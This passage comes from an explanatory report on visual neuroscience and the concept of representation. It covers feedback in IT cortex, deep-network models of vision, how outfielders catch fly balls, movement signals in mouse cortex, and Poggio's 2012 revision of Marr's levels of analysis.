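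Kar and James DiCarlo obtained more direct evidence in 2021 by using a drug to silence part of the prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with IT, while monkeys identified objects. The late activity in IT then carried less information about the objects, and the monkeys did worse on images for which this information normally appears late. The feedback is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of recognition. The drug could also have affected the monkeys' decisions directly, but that would not explain why activity in IT changed.

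It is less clear what the late activity represents. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* notes that IT responses change over time even when the image does not, and interprets some of the changes as error signals, which indicate a mismatch between an area's input and a higher area's prediction. If so, a cell's firing might indicate a face at one moment and a mismatch at the next. A decoder could identify the object from either response, so its success does not show which response the rest of the brain uses.

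### Distant shapes that help

Michael Herzog and Aaron Clarke based a different argument on crowding, the difficulty of making out a shape in peripheral vision when other shapes surround it. The usual explanation fits a feed-forward hierarchy. Cells in higher areas respond to larger regions, so they combine the target with nearby shapes and lose details that later stages cannot recover. If so, adding more shapes should make the target harder to see, or at best make no difference.

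Experiments in Herzog's laboratory found otherwise. People looked to one side of two short vertical lines, one above the other, and judged whether the lower line was shifted left or right. Drawing a square around the lines made this much harder. But with a row of similar squares added on both sides, people could judge the shift much better again, even though the new squares were farther from the lines than the first. Apparently the squares formed their own group and the lines stood out from it.

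The editorial *Hierarchical Object Representations in the Visual Cortex and Computer Vision* reports Herzog and Clarke's conclusion that visual processing is global and iterative, not purely local and feed-forward. Shapes far from the lines change how well people see the lines, which is very strong evidence that processing is global. The evidence that it is iterative is less direct, because a feed-forward system with enough layers could in principle preserve the details of the lines, work out which shapes belong together and only then discard unneeded details. The results with the squares do rule out a hierarchy that, like HMAX, combines neighbouring features at every step and never returns to the details.

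### What a good prediction proves

Both sides of the dispute over deep networks as models of human vision accept that the networks predict much of what the ventral stream does, but they disagree about how much such predictions explain. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* describes deep networks as the best available predictors of responses in V4 and IT, and treats feed-forward processing as a good first approximation.

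In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network can predict brain activity well while relying on different image features from the brain. Researchers usually predict a nerve cell's responses by fitting a weighted sum of the network's units to the recordings. In ordinary photographs, many features occur together, such as a cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so the fit can succeed even if the cell responds to shape and the units respond to texture. The earlier example of two sensors facing the same lamp has the same problem.

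Bowers and colleagues recommended experiments that separate such features. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did one in 2019, using altered pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, and standard networks mostly by texture. This is evidence against the networks as explanations of how people recognise objects, however well they score on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also found that training a network on pictures with unreliable textures made it rely more on shape, so the difference between people and standard networks is not evidence against feed-forward processing itself.

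Adding loops to networks has helped, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the loops themselves. Networks with loops within and between layers can reproduce changes over time in the ventral stream's responses, which ordinary feed-forward networks cannot. Some recurrent networks also match the solution times in IT fairly well. But *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, which compared people with many networks on hidden, cluttered and otherwise degraded objects, could not separate the benefit of recurrence from the benefit of a larger network.

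By 2025, larger networks no longer reliably made better models of the brain. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks and found that predictions of neural activity stopped improving with size, while agreement with human choices continued to rise. Thomas Serre, who had led the 2007 comparison with people, reported with Drew Linsley and Pinyuan Feng that as networks became more accurate, their similarity to primate vision levelled off on three sets of tests, and in some cases fell. The two groups used different tests of behaviour, which may be why their findings about it differ. Both findings weaken an assumption behind much of the earlier work, that networks become more like the brain as they get better at recognising objects.

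### Loops and representations

The evidence about loops doesn't settle whether representations drive recognition. HMAX has no loops between its layers, yet its units meet the definition of a representation used so far. A C1 unit for vertical edges carries information about whether its region contains one, and later layers use that information. The unit can be wrong, as when a shadow produces the same pattern of light. In the 2007 model, training gave the features their weights because they helped to distinguish animals from other things, which is the kind of history that Dretske required. Researchers can also check that the units matter by changing their values and seeing the answer change. Serre and colleagues did a "lesion study" of this kind on their model. The same check is possible in a language model, which passes signals forward through its layers to compute each next word.

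Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky did the corresponding experiment in monkeys in 2006. They trained the animals to decide whether a noisy picture showed a face, then stimulated groups of IT cells that responded mainly to faces. The stimulation made the monkeys report faces more often. This is the same kind of evidence as when stimulating MT shifts judgements of motion, because the effect matched what the cells normally respond to. It would be evidence that representations drive behaviour whether the signals from these cells went straight on to other areas or looped back first.

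A system can also be full of loops and contain no representations. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can fall into a common rhythm because each continuously affects the other by shaking the beam slightly. But neither clock responds because of any information the shaking carries, and nobody connected them for that purpose. Within a larger system, a loop may have no effect on behaviour. If we connected the idle first unit in the earlier two-unit network back to itself, it could store a record of the lamp indefinitely, but the record would still not affect the output.

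Recurrent connections may matter more under the stricter standard of Barack and Krakauer, who require that a representation can occur without its usual cause. In a strictly feed-forward system that receives signals only from the eyes, activity passes through and stops soon after the image is gone. Such a system can mistake a bush for a dog, but it cannot produce its "dog" activity when nothing in view resembles a dog. Picturing a dog with closed eyes requires activity that continues or starts inside the brain, and recurrent connections are the obvious way to provide it. An experimenter could test whether the late activity in IT meets this standard by checking whether it returns when a monkey remembers an object that is no longer on the screen, and whether altering it at that point changes the monkey's choice.

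## Perception during action: catching balls and running mice, from the 1990s to 2026

In most of the experiments described so far, the people or animals kept still and looked at a screen. Outside the laboratory, people often move while they look, and their movement changes what they see. William Warren, a psychologist at Brown University, thinks a theory of vision should start from this fact. In *Does this computational theory solve the right problem*, Warren (2012) agrees with Marr that researchers must know the goal of vision before they can explain how it works, and says that Marr took much of this idea from James Gibson. But he argues that Marr chose the wrong goal. Marr thought vision produces a general description of the scene that the viewer can use for any purpose, while Warren, like Gibson, thinks vision exists to control action.

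### What vision is for

Textbooks often say that infinitely many scenes could produce the same flat image, so the visual system has to use prior knowledge to infer which scene is most likely. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, calls this reasoning circular, because an animal would need to know about the world before it could see it. He prefers Gibson's hypothesis that for every property an animal can perceive, some pattern of stimulation, however complex, specifies it. A pattern specifies a property if, in the animal's normal surroundings, the laws of nature ensure that the pattern occurs only when the property is present.

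One of Warren's examples is an African fish that generates a weak electric field and senses objects by the "shadows" they cast on its skin. A shadow's width depends on the object's size and distance, so the fish cannot judge distance from width alone. But the steepness of the shadow's edge, divided by the strength of its centre, depends on distance and hardly at all on the size or material of most objects. Fish that had learned to swim to the nearer of two objects made the choices this ratio predicts. Metal spheres are an exception, because a sphere at 3 centimetres produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 centimetres, and the fish misjudged the distance of spheres by the expected 1.5 centimetres.

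Warren uses the fish to show that an animal can perceive distance without solving an impossible inference problem. The fish is also an example of representation by the definition used so far. Some state in the fish carries information about distance, guides its swimming because it carries that information, and is wrong about the distance of metal spheres. Gibson's hypothesis is about what information reaches the animal, and an animal that picks up this information may still represent what the information specifies.

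The charge of circularity does little damage to Marr. His 1976 stereo network relied on most surfaces being smooth, but this assumption was built into the connections between cells, and evolution could have produced such connections without any animal first having to see that surfaces are smooth. The disagreement about the goal of vision is more serious. Gibson proposed, for example, that a moving animal steers by the point from which the whole image seems to stream outward, which marks its direction of travel. An animal that keeps this point inside openings and away from obstacles can get through a wood without working out the shape and distance of every tree.

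According to Rogers's *Optic Flow* (2021), few researchers now deny that perception evolved to serve action. But a general description of a scene might serve many different actions efficiently, since someone who knows where a chair is can walk round it, sit on it or move it. To decide between Marr and Gibson, we therefore have to find out what information people use in particular tasks.

Willems (2011), in *Re-appreciating the why of cognition*, suggests keeping Marr's top level but specifying what the person is currently trying to do. People read a poem and a car manual for different reasons, and may process the words differently. McClamrock had argued more generally that a part's function depends on its context. As evidence, Willems cites a study by Steven Tipper and colleagues in which the shape of a door handle affected people's reaction times when they judged its shape, but not when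 they judged its colour. Seeing a handle therefore does not always prepare the hand to grasp it. This is a problem for theories in which an object automatically triggers an action, but it is compatible with Marr's account, because the task might have affected only what happened after early vision.

### Reaching a ball without predicting its flight

A baseball outfielder has to run to where a high ball will land. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, trace the traditional explanation of how fielders do this to Saxberg. In this explanation, the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, then runs to the predicted landing point and waits. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could reach the landing point without any prediction.

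Suppose that the ball leaves the bat at the height of the fielder's eyes and comes straight toward the fielder, and ignore air resistance. Let y be the ball's height above eye level, z its horizontal distance from the fielder, and γ the angle at which the fielder looks up at it. Then tan γ = y/z, which is how high the ball appears on an upright pane of glass one metre in front of the fielder's eyes. If the ball stays up for T seconds, its height after t seconds is

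y = (g/2) t (T − t)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder who is already standing at the landing point sees the ball approach at a constant horizontal speed v, so z = v(T − t). Dividing y by z gives

tan γ = gt / 2v

The ball's image therefore rises up the pane at a constant rate, even while the ball is falling. To a viewer standing anywhere else, the image speeds up or slows down. The table gives tan γ for a ball that stays up for 4 seconds and travels horizontally at 15 metres per second.

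| Seconds after launch | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 10 m too far back | Fielder 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 2.94 |

If the image is slowing down, the fielder should run forward, and if it is speeding up, the fielder should run back. Now suppose the fielder runs so that the image climbs at a constant rate c. Then tan γ = ct, and since tan γ is also y/z,

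z = y / ct = (g / 2c)(T − t)

The distance z reaches zero when t = T, so the fielder meets the ball as it returns to eye height. The fielder needs to know only whether the image is speeding up or slowing down, not T, v, g or where the ball will land. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. For balls hit to one side, they add a second rule, such as running so that the ball stays in the same horizontal direction.

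In 1995, Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a rival theory that also doesn't rely on prediction. In this theory, fielders run so that the ball's image follows a straight line, which keeps its upward and sideways movement in proportion.

### Changing the ball's flight

For an ordinary fly ball, all three theories predict a successful catch and similar running paths, so they are hard to tell apart by watching real games. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) got around this by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, sending some balls along paths that no real ball could take. They tested eight men and four women, all experienced players according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). The players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the team recorded the positions of their heads and gloves (*How to Catch a Fly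 Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010).

A fielder who has worked out the landing point from the launch should keep running to that point after the ball changes course. A fielder who is cancelling optical acceleration should change speed when the ball's image changes speed. A fielder who is keeping the image on a straight line should also change their sideways speed, to keep it in step with their forward or backward speed. Fink and colleagues found that the players' movements matched optical acceleration cancellation but neither of the alternatives. They concluded that vision can guide the run "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". Brown University (2010) reported Warren's view that this finding contradicts popular theories in which people have a model of physical laws in their heads.

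The experiment is strong evidence that the players did not rely on a single prediction made at the start. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because a fielder who kept recalculating the landing point would also respond when the ball changed course. It also does not show that the players managed without representations. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration needs some internal state that registers whether the ball's image is speeding up. This state carries information about whether the ball will land in front of or behind the fielder, and practice has presumably linked it to running for that reason. The state would be wrong if an experimenter made a ball shoot upward and then dropped it short. It therefore meets the same definition of representation as the arm angle in Watt's governor, although it represents much less than a simulation of the whole flight would.

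### Anticipating where things will be

Prediction is clearly useful when a target disappears. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, gave people a virtual ball that vanished for the last tenth of its flight, about a third of a second. The ball started 40 metres away and came down 3 metres from where the person had been standing. Across trials, gravity and ball size were normal, 10 per cent greater or 10 per cent smaller. The participants ran toward the place where they expected the ball to land, and pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. They never learned whether they had been right. The analysis included 11 people, who each completed 900 trials.

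The team's theory combines what the fielder sees with two facts about the world, the ball's true size and the strength of gravity. At launch, the time the ball will stay up is

T = 2sγ′ / gθ

where s is the ball's true diameter, θ is the angle it covers in the fielder's view and γ′ is how fast the line of sight to the ball is rising. The reasoning is that s/θ gives the ball's distance, that multiplying the distance by γ′ gives its upward speed, and that a ball with upward speed u comes back down after 2u/g seconds. For example, a football 22 centimetres across covers 0.0055 radians at 40 metres. If the line of sight rises at 0.43 radians per second, the ball will stay up for about 3.5 seconds. From this time and the ball's apparent movement, the fielder can estimate the landing point, and can keep updating the estimate while running.

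Someone who relies on g to estimate the time will overestimate it by 10 per cent if gravity is 10 per cent stronger than they assume. Optical acceleration cancellation does not use the strength of gravity, so Aguado and López-Moliner could separate the two theories by altering gravity in a simulation. When gravity was stronger, people took more curved paths toward balls in front of them and less curved paths toward balls behind them. The predictive theory reproduced this pattern when its estimate of gravity was a weighted average of Earth's gravity (19 per cent) and the simulated gravity (81 per cent). A simulated fielder who cancelled optical acceleration could not reproduce it, even with extra adjustable settings.

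Past experience influenced the button presses more strongly. In strong gravity, people thought the ball would stay up longer than it did, and with larger balls they pressed too early. The size of these errors suggested that people gave familiar gravity and familiar size about half the weight. This makes sense if people rely more on what they know when there is nothing to see.

These results conflict less with Fink's than they seem to. Aguado and López-Moliner note that under normal gravity their theory and optical acceleration cancellation predict almost the same paths. Their theory had only a modest advantage in their own data, accounting for about 98 per cent of the variation in people's speed, compared with 94 to 96 per cent for optical acceleration cancellation. Hiding the ball before it landed, in a task where nobody had to catch it, may also have encouraged people to predict. And a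 fielder whose movements are tuned to Earth's gravity need not have a separate internal state that represents gravity, just as no cell in Marr's stereo network represents the smoothness of surfaces. Aguado and López-Moliner lean toward this reading.

People may need only a simple memory to act on a target they cannot see. Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, had people walk to intercept a target that changed speed. They adjusted their direction to the new speed if the target stayed visible after the change, but turned by a constant angle if it was hidden. A person with a good simulation of the target would have adjusted in both cases, so Zhao found no evidence for an internal model of the target's motion. But people who turned while the target was hidden still relied on some internal state that lasted after it disappeared, even if that was only a learned habit of turning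 by that angle.

Eye movements are better evidence that people anticipate particular places. Cricket batsmen look ahead to the point where they expect the ball to bounce. In *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* (2019), people steered along a path marked by points that appeared one after another. When the next point did not appear, they often looked where it should have been, although other points were visible. Nothing there could have attracted their eyes, so some internal state must have specified where to look. That state could be a model of the path or just a memory of the usual spacing.

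Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach the ball in time, and optical acceleration cancellation only guides how they run. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not base this judgement on optical acceleration. A fielder who gives up on a ball, or leaves it to a teammate, has to take account of a future outcome that depends on how fast they can run.

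Another argument for internal models is that signals take time to travel through the nervous system, so a person who only reacts to what they see will always be slightly late. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, pointed out that earlier tests of Chapman's strategy had ignored this delay and the runner's acceleration. But the delay alone does not make an internal model necessary. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, showed that a simulated reach can stay stable despite the delay if guided by information about the time left before contact.

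### Running mice

Running itself may change how the visual system responds, which is another way a person running to catch a ball differs from a seated viewer. In 2010 Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker recorded from the visual cortex of mice that could run on a floating ball while their heads stayed still. When a mouse began to run, most cells more than doubled their response to a visual pattern. The cells still responded most to the same patterns as before, and their average firing when there was nothing to see did not change. Cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, did not respond more strongly, so the increase arose after the signals had left the eyes and was not just a result of the pupils widening.

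Two studies from 2019 found that brain activity is also related to smaller movements. Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded from more than 10,000 cells in the visual cortex of mice and filmed the animals' faces. Much of the activity that researchers had regarded as noise followed the movements of the face, and similar signals appeared across the forebrain. When the mice saw pictures, the visual signals added to the movement signals without replacing them. Simon Musall, Anne Churchland and colleagues studied mice that were making decisions, and found that movement accounted for more of the activity across the cortex than the task did. Movements that the task did not require, such as fidgeting, accounted for the most activity.

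These findings are a reason to interpret decoding results cautiously. If a mouse tends to twitch its whiskers just before it chooses left, an experimenter could predict the choice from cells that respond only to whisker movements. Musall and colleagues found cells that had similar average activity during the task but responded to quite different mixtures of movements and task events.

### The brain-wide map

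The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, recorded from most of the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The teams inserted fine electrode probes 699 times and obtained 621,733 signals from 279 brain areas. Some signals combined several cells, but the teams could confidently attribute 75,708 to single cells. The main analyses covered 201 areas.

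In a typical trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. The patch was sometimes faint or absent, but for long runs of trials one side was four times as likely as the other to be correct. The mice learned to use this imbalance. They were right on 81 per cent of all trials and on 59 per cent of those with no patch, where random guessing would have given 50 per cent.

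Because the mice were right on about four trials in five, the side of the patch usually matched the direction of the turn. A decoder that seems to detect the patch may therefore be detecting the turn, much as the two units in the earlier network both followed the lamp. To separate the two, Meshulam and colleagues also compared trials that differed in only one respect. By this test, only 0.5 per cent of cells responded to the side of the patch in the first tenth of a second, and 4 per cent reflected the coming choice in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Even in visual cortex, no more than about 10 per cent of cells distinguished the two sides, probably in part because many of them responded to parts of the screen where the patch never appeared.

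Movement signals were much more common. The researchers could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas (81 per cent). In most areas, the activity of more than half the cells varied with the movement of the nose, paws, pupil or tongue. Reward signals appeared in nearly all areas, but many rose and fell with the mouse's licking, about ten times a second, so they may reflect drinking more than the reward itself.

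Decoding wheel speed can mislead because mice tend to turn the wheel in similar ways. From one mouse's brain activity, a decoder can partly predict the speed of a wheel that a different mouse turned in another session, even though that activity cannot have caused the movement. Meshulam and colleagues subtracted this false success from their results to arrive at the figure of 163 areas.

The visual signals seem to follow roughly the sequence of stages that Marr and the feed-forward models assumed. Activity began to differ between left and right patches after about 34 milliseconds in the visual thalamus, 42 in the primary visual cortex and 57 to 78 in two further visual areas. The difference appeared after 100 to 120 milliseconds in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where it built up gradually. Cells there also reflected the choice. But signals about the choice were widespread, and some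 of the strongest were in the hindbrain, which researchers had seldom studied in such tasks.

Meshulam and colleagues say that their data rule out the idea that only a few brain systems produce a given behaviour. The recordings show that information about the choice is not confined to a few areas, but they cannot show how many of the areas carrying it contribute to the choice, since some may only receive a copy, as may happen in LIP. The movement signals could also be commands to the muscles, copies of those commands, sensations from the moving body or a general state of alertness. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some of the activity preceding a movement does not help to cause it.

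### Representations that depend on context

The mouse recordings are good evidence that studies of vision should take the animal's behaviour into account, but they do not show that behaviour needs no representation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a mouse is still, a pattern on the left makes cell A fire 3 times and cell B once, and a pattern on the right does the reverse. If running doubles both responses, as Niell and Stryker found for most cells, the left pattern gives 6 and 2 and the right pattern 2 and 6. If running instead adds 2 to each response, the left pattern gives 5 and 3 and the right pattern 3 and 5. In every case, A fires more than B only when the pattern is on the left, so a later area that compares the two cells will get the side right whether or not the mouse is running.

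An experimenter who recorded only from cell A could be misled. When running adds 2 spikes to each cell's response, 3 spikes from A mean "left" if the mouse is still and "right" if it is running. A decoder trained on cell A in still mice would make mistakes with running ones, although the two cells together represent the side correctly throughout. A single cell's activity can therefore indicate different things depending on the animal's behaviour, while the population still carries the information that the animal uses.

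The case against representation rests mainly on tasks like catching, where the evidence concerns what people need to represent. A fielder can probably reach an ordinary fly ball without representing its landing point. We know less about the internal states that guide the run, because Fink and colleagues changed the light reaching the players' eyes but did not directly alter their brain activity. A more direct test would keep the ball's flight the same and alter the activity of cells that respond when an image speeds up, as Newsome and colleagues did with motion cells in monkeys. If the fielder then ran back from a ball that was going to land in front, it would be hard to deny that those cells represent something about the ball.

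One can also reject Marr's general description and keep representations. In *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world*, Glennerster (2016) thinks that animals must use some kind of representation when they fetch an object that is out of view. But in *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, Glennerster and Stazicker doubt that these representations are usually a single three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Participants in Glennerster's laboratory compared the distances of objects in a virtual scene that expanded around them. Their answers were consistent from one trial to the next, but no single map could produce them all, because one series of comparisons implied that object A was farther away than object D and another implied that it was nearer.

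Glennerster and Stazicker propose that the brain compares its current state with many stored ones and produces the output paired with the closest match. The current state is a long list of firing rates that includes the person's goals as well as what they see. A simplified list might have four entries, for a cup on the left, a cup on the right, thirst and a wish to tidy up, each either 1 or 0. A thirsty person who sees a cup on the left is in state (1, 0, 1, 0). One stored state, (1, 0, 1, 0), leads to drinking, and another, (1, 0, 0, 1), leads to putting the cup away. Multiplying the current list by each stored list, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score of 2 for drinking and 1 for tidying, so the person drinks. If the person wanted to tidy up instead, the same view would lead them to put the cup away.

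In this scheme, perception cannot be separated from what the person is trying to do, which contradicts the second assumption that critics found in Marr. Yet the entry for the cup still carries information about where the cup is, and it guides the hand because it carries that information. It can also be wrong. Glennerster and Stazicker compare the stored states to a list of reflexes, so Ramsey might say that the states only pass on an effect, like the firing pin in a gun.

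## Poggio and Stevens reassess Marr, 2012

If a fielder's run is tuned to gravity, or a person has stored states that pair a view and a goal with an action, something must have produced that tuning or those states. Marr wrote little in *Vision* about how a brain acquires the representations and computations it uses. Tomaso Poggio, who had worked with Marr on both stereo theories, tried to correct this in 2012, in an issue of *Perception* dedicated to Marr. The same issue included Warren's criticism of Marr's goal for vision and a paper by Kent Stevens. Stevens took his doctorate at MIT in 1979 and, according to the University of Oregon's *Portrait of Kent Stevens*, began making stimuli for vision experiments under Marr.

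### The level that Marr replaced

In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) traces Marr's three levels to a paper he and Werner Reichardt wrote in 1976 about the fly's visual system. Its levels were cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. When Poggio and Marr discussed the scheme at length that spring, Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Poggio still thinks Marr was right, because the change gave computational neuroscience its approach.

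Reichardt and Poggio had argued that researchers need to study a nervous system at all levels at once, because what they learn at a higher level helps them choose the right experiments at a lower one. In *Vision*, Marr stressed instead that explanations at different levels are largely independent, just as a software engineer can ignore most details of the hardware. Poggio considers this a useful message for its time, when few people studied the computations for their own sake, but he thinks it neglected how the levels inform each other. By 2012 he wanted theories that make predictions at several levels, so that an experiment on single cells could count against a theory of what vision computes.

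The substitution also removed the animal's behaviour from the scheme. A description of what a fly does has to mention where it is flying and what it is chasing, but a theorist can describe how to compute depth from two images without mentioning behaviour at all. Marr's critics could reasonably see this as a step toward studying cognition apart from its behavioural context. The change did not commit Marr to that approach, because a theorist can also describe the computation that steers a fly.

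### Learning and evolution as levels

Poggio's revised list has five levels, which from top to bottom are evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and "wetware, hardware, circuits and components". He finds it surprising that *Vision* leaves out learning, since Marr's early theories were about how the cerebellum and other brain areas store associations. Poggio thinks a description of how a brain learns, and of the assumptions it starts with, may be deeper and more useful than a description of what it ends up knowing.

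Marr's assumptions about the world are easy to restate as assumptions of a learner. Suppose a learner has examples in which the input xᵢ goes with the output yᵢ, and wants a function f that will also work for new inputs. Infinitely many functions fit the examples. A common method, called regularisation, chooses the one that makes the following total as small as possible:

(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (fₙ)² + λ × (roughness of f), where the squared terms measure how badly f fits each of the n examples

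Here fₙ is short for f(xₙ) − yₙ, the error on the last example, and λ sets how much smoothness matters compared with fit. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, points out that the assumptions Marr needed to match the two eyes' images correspond to the last term of an equation like this one. Any learner needs similar assumptions, although Marr's had seemed specific to stereo vision.

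In Poggio's scheme, such assumptions come from evolution. He doubts that better learning algorithms alone explain why people learn so well, and thinks people must also start with a great deal of built-in knowledge. He wants to know how evolution produced the ability to learn, and suggests that it may have started with reflexes and simple associative memories, then added ways of combining memories.

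Two colleagues objected, and Poggio printed their remarks at the end of his paper. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on the 3D model, replied that learning has three levels of its own: the mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms, and the mechanisms in the cortex that carry them out. On this view, researchers can apply Marr's scheme to learning just as they can to stereo vision or shape recognition. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is simply one kind of learning algorithm. If it is, learning and evolution are different answers to a question at the algorithmic level. He also could not see how anyone could describe a system completely at the "learning" level, as they can at each of Marr's levels.

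Leibo's objection is sound if a level is a way of describing what a system is doing now. Explaining how an engineer designed a cash register does not describe, in any amount of detail, how it adds. The objection matters less if levels only sort an investigator's questions, as Kersten, West and Brook read them, because "how did it come to work this way?" is a fair question to add. Poggio largely concedes the logic, admitting that other schemes may be more consistent, but says he wants his list to reflect what scientists now accept as understanding. Molecular biologists, for example, were once satisfied with finding the gene responsible for a disease, but now they expect to learn about the network of reactions in which the gene takes part.

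### Teaching a machine without knowing its algorithm

Poggio treats learning as a kind of understanding because knowing how a system learns can be enough to build one. If engineers know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects, they can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithm the machine ends up using or which facts about the world it exploits.

A small example with invented features shows how this can happen. A program describes each picture by whether it contains a furry texture, a rounded outline and straight edges. Each feature has a weight, which starts at 0. The program adds up the weights of the features that are present and answers "animal" if the total is above 0. Whenever it misses an animal, it adds 1 to the weight of every feature in that picture. Whenever it reports an animal that isn't there, it subtracts 1 from the weight of every feature in that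 picture.

A cat is furry and rounded. Its total is 0, so the program misses it and changes the weights to 1, 1 and 0. The next picture is a rug, which is furry with straight edges. Its total is 1, so the program wrongly reports an animal and changes the weights to 0, 1 and −1. It now classifies both pictures correctly, and would also recognise a lizard by its rounded outline. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights but never decided that fur should have a weight of 0. Anyone can see what happened when there are three weights, but nobody can tell by looking when there are millions.

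The program still has an algorithm, even if its programmer doesn't know what it is, so training a machine successfully isn't evidence that it works without representations. It also doesn't show which internal states affect the machine's behaviour. In the example, the program still detects fur, but fur no longer affects the answer, as with the idle unit in the earlier two-unit network.

Poggio reports that some researchers consider an account of learning an adequate explanation by itself. In his view, the idea that one can solve hard problems without understanding the computation is oversimplified, though not far from the truth. He thinks a scientist still needs all the levels for full understanding.

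### A hundred million images of one object

The most detailed argument in Poggio's paper is about how many examples a learner needs, which learning theorists call sample complexity. People can often recognise a new face after seeing it once. Poggio says this is hard because a single object can produce an enormous number of different images.

He assumes a visual field of about 10 degrees and a resolution of a few minutes of arc, a minute being a sixtieth of a degree. Moving the object up, down or sideways gives more than 1,000 distinguishable images. This is a cautious figure, because steps of 5 minutes of arc would give 120 positions across and 120 down, or 14,400 in all. Turning the object in depth, so that different sides face the viewer, multiplies the number by more than another 1,000. Tilting it in the plane of the image gives a factor of more than 10, and changing its size gives another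 10:

10³ × 10³ × 10 × 10 = 10⁸

For comparison, Poggio guesses that people can distinguish at most 100 to 1,000 types of dog. Even with 1,000 types, the variation due to viewpoint is 100,000 times greater. A visual system would therefore gain much more from learning to ignore changes of viewpoint than differences between types of dog.

Viewpoint makes recognition hard because moving an object can change its image more than replacing it with a different object. For example, in a row of six pixels, object A lights two neighbouring pixels, and object B lights two pixels with a gap between them. At the left end of the row, A looks like 110000 and B like 101000. Farther to the right, A looks like 000110. The two images of A differ in four pixels, while A and B at the left end differ in only two. Suppose a classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar image it has stored. If it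 has stored A on the right and B on the left, it will label A on the left as B. To be sure of recognising A anywhere in the row, it would have to store A in all five positions.

Now suppose the program first slides two templates, 11 and 101, along the row. For each template, it records the largest number of lit pixels that line up with the 1s at any position. Object A gives 2 for the first template and 1 for the second, and object B gives 1 and 2, wherever they are in the row. If the classifier compares these pairs of numbers instead of the pixels, it needs only one labelled picture of each object. The complex units in HMAX work the same way.

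Poggio calls such a set of numbers a signature. With his estimates, each kind of change that the signature ignores reduces the number of images the classifier has to tell apart:

| Changes the signature ignores | Different images of one object that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 |
| Position | 100,000 |
| Position and size | 10,000 |
| Position, size and tilt | 1,000 |
| Position, size, tilt and rotation in depth | 1 |

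In Poggio's example, the task is to pick out one person's face from others. He says that if different people's faces are farther apart than the noise in the data, the number of examples needed falls from about 10⁸ to 1.

That figure covers only labelled examples. In Poggio's theory, a young animal learns how images change by watching things move, since two images a moment apart usually show the same object. Nobody has to tell the animal what it is seeing, but this unsupervised learning may still require very many images. The starting figure of 100 million is probably also too high for many learners, because one that could fill in the gaps between similar views would not need to see them all.

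The reduction in the last row of the table is the hardest to achieve. Poggio says one can prove that networks with many layers can compute signatures that stay the same under any affine transformation of an image, meaning any combination of shifting, turning, stretching and slanting. That covers changes in position, size and tilt. But turning a head from front to profile reveals an ear that was not in the first image, and no affine transformation can add it. By Poggio's numbers, the proof therefore accounts for cutting the images a learner needs from 100 million to about 1,000. The remaining reduction depends on learning how objects of that kind look from different sides.

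The argument may also explain why the visual cortex has layers. Poggio and the mathematician Steve Smale had been puzzled since 2003 that learning theory gave no general reason to prefer several layers to one. Poggio conjectures that the layers build up signatures step by step, first for parts of an object and then for the whole. If connections between cells strengthen when the cells are active together, he expects each cell's preferences to depend on how images typically move and change within the region it responds to. Physiologists could test this, so the theory makes predictions at more than one level, as Poggio says a theory should.

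### What a signature leaves out

Poggio's argument depends on representations, and he frames the problem as how to learn a good one. A signature meets the definition of a representation that this report has used so far, and it can be wrong, as when two people look alike. Training also gives it the history that Dretske required, as it did for the features in the 2007 model.

A representation that ignores position is good for recognising a cup but useless for picking it up. Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell University who had worked with Poggio on vision in the 1980s, makes a related but broader complaint in the same issue of *Perception*. Marr had written that to see is to know what is where by looking. Edelman thinks this wrongly assumes that a scene contains a definite list of objects, independent of who is looking. He notes that even when people only have to mark which pixels of a photograph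 belong together, each viewer produces a different description.

He also doubts that a complete 3D description would be very useful. It would list the position, orientation and reflectance of every surface, and the viewer would still have to work out what the surfaces were. Labelling every object from a fixed list would not solve this. Someone may be looking for "something to swat a fly with", which no such list contains, and might choose a newspaper or a slipper depending on what is within reach.

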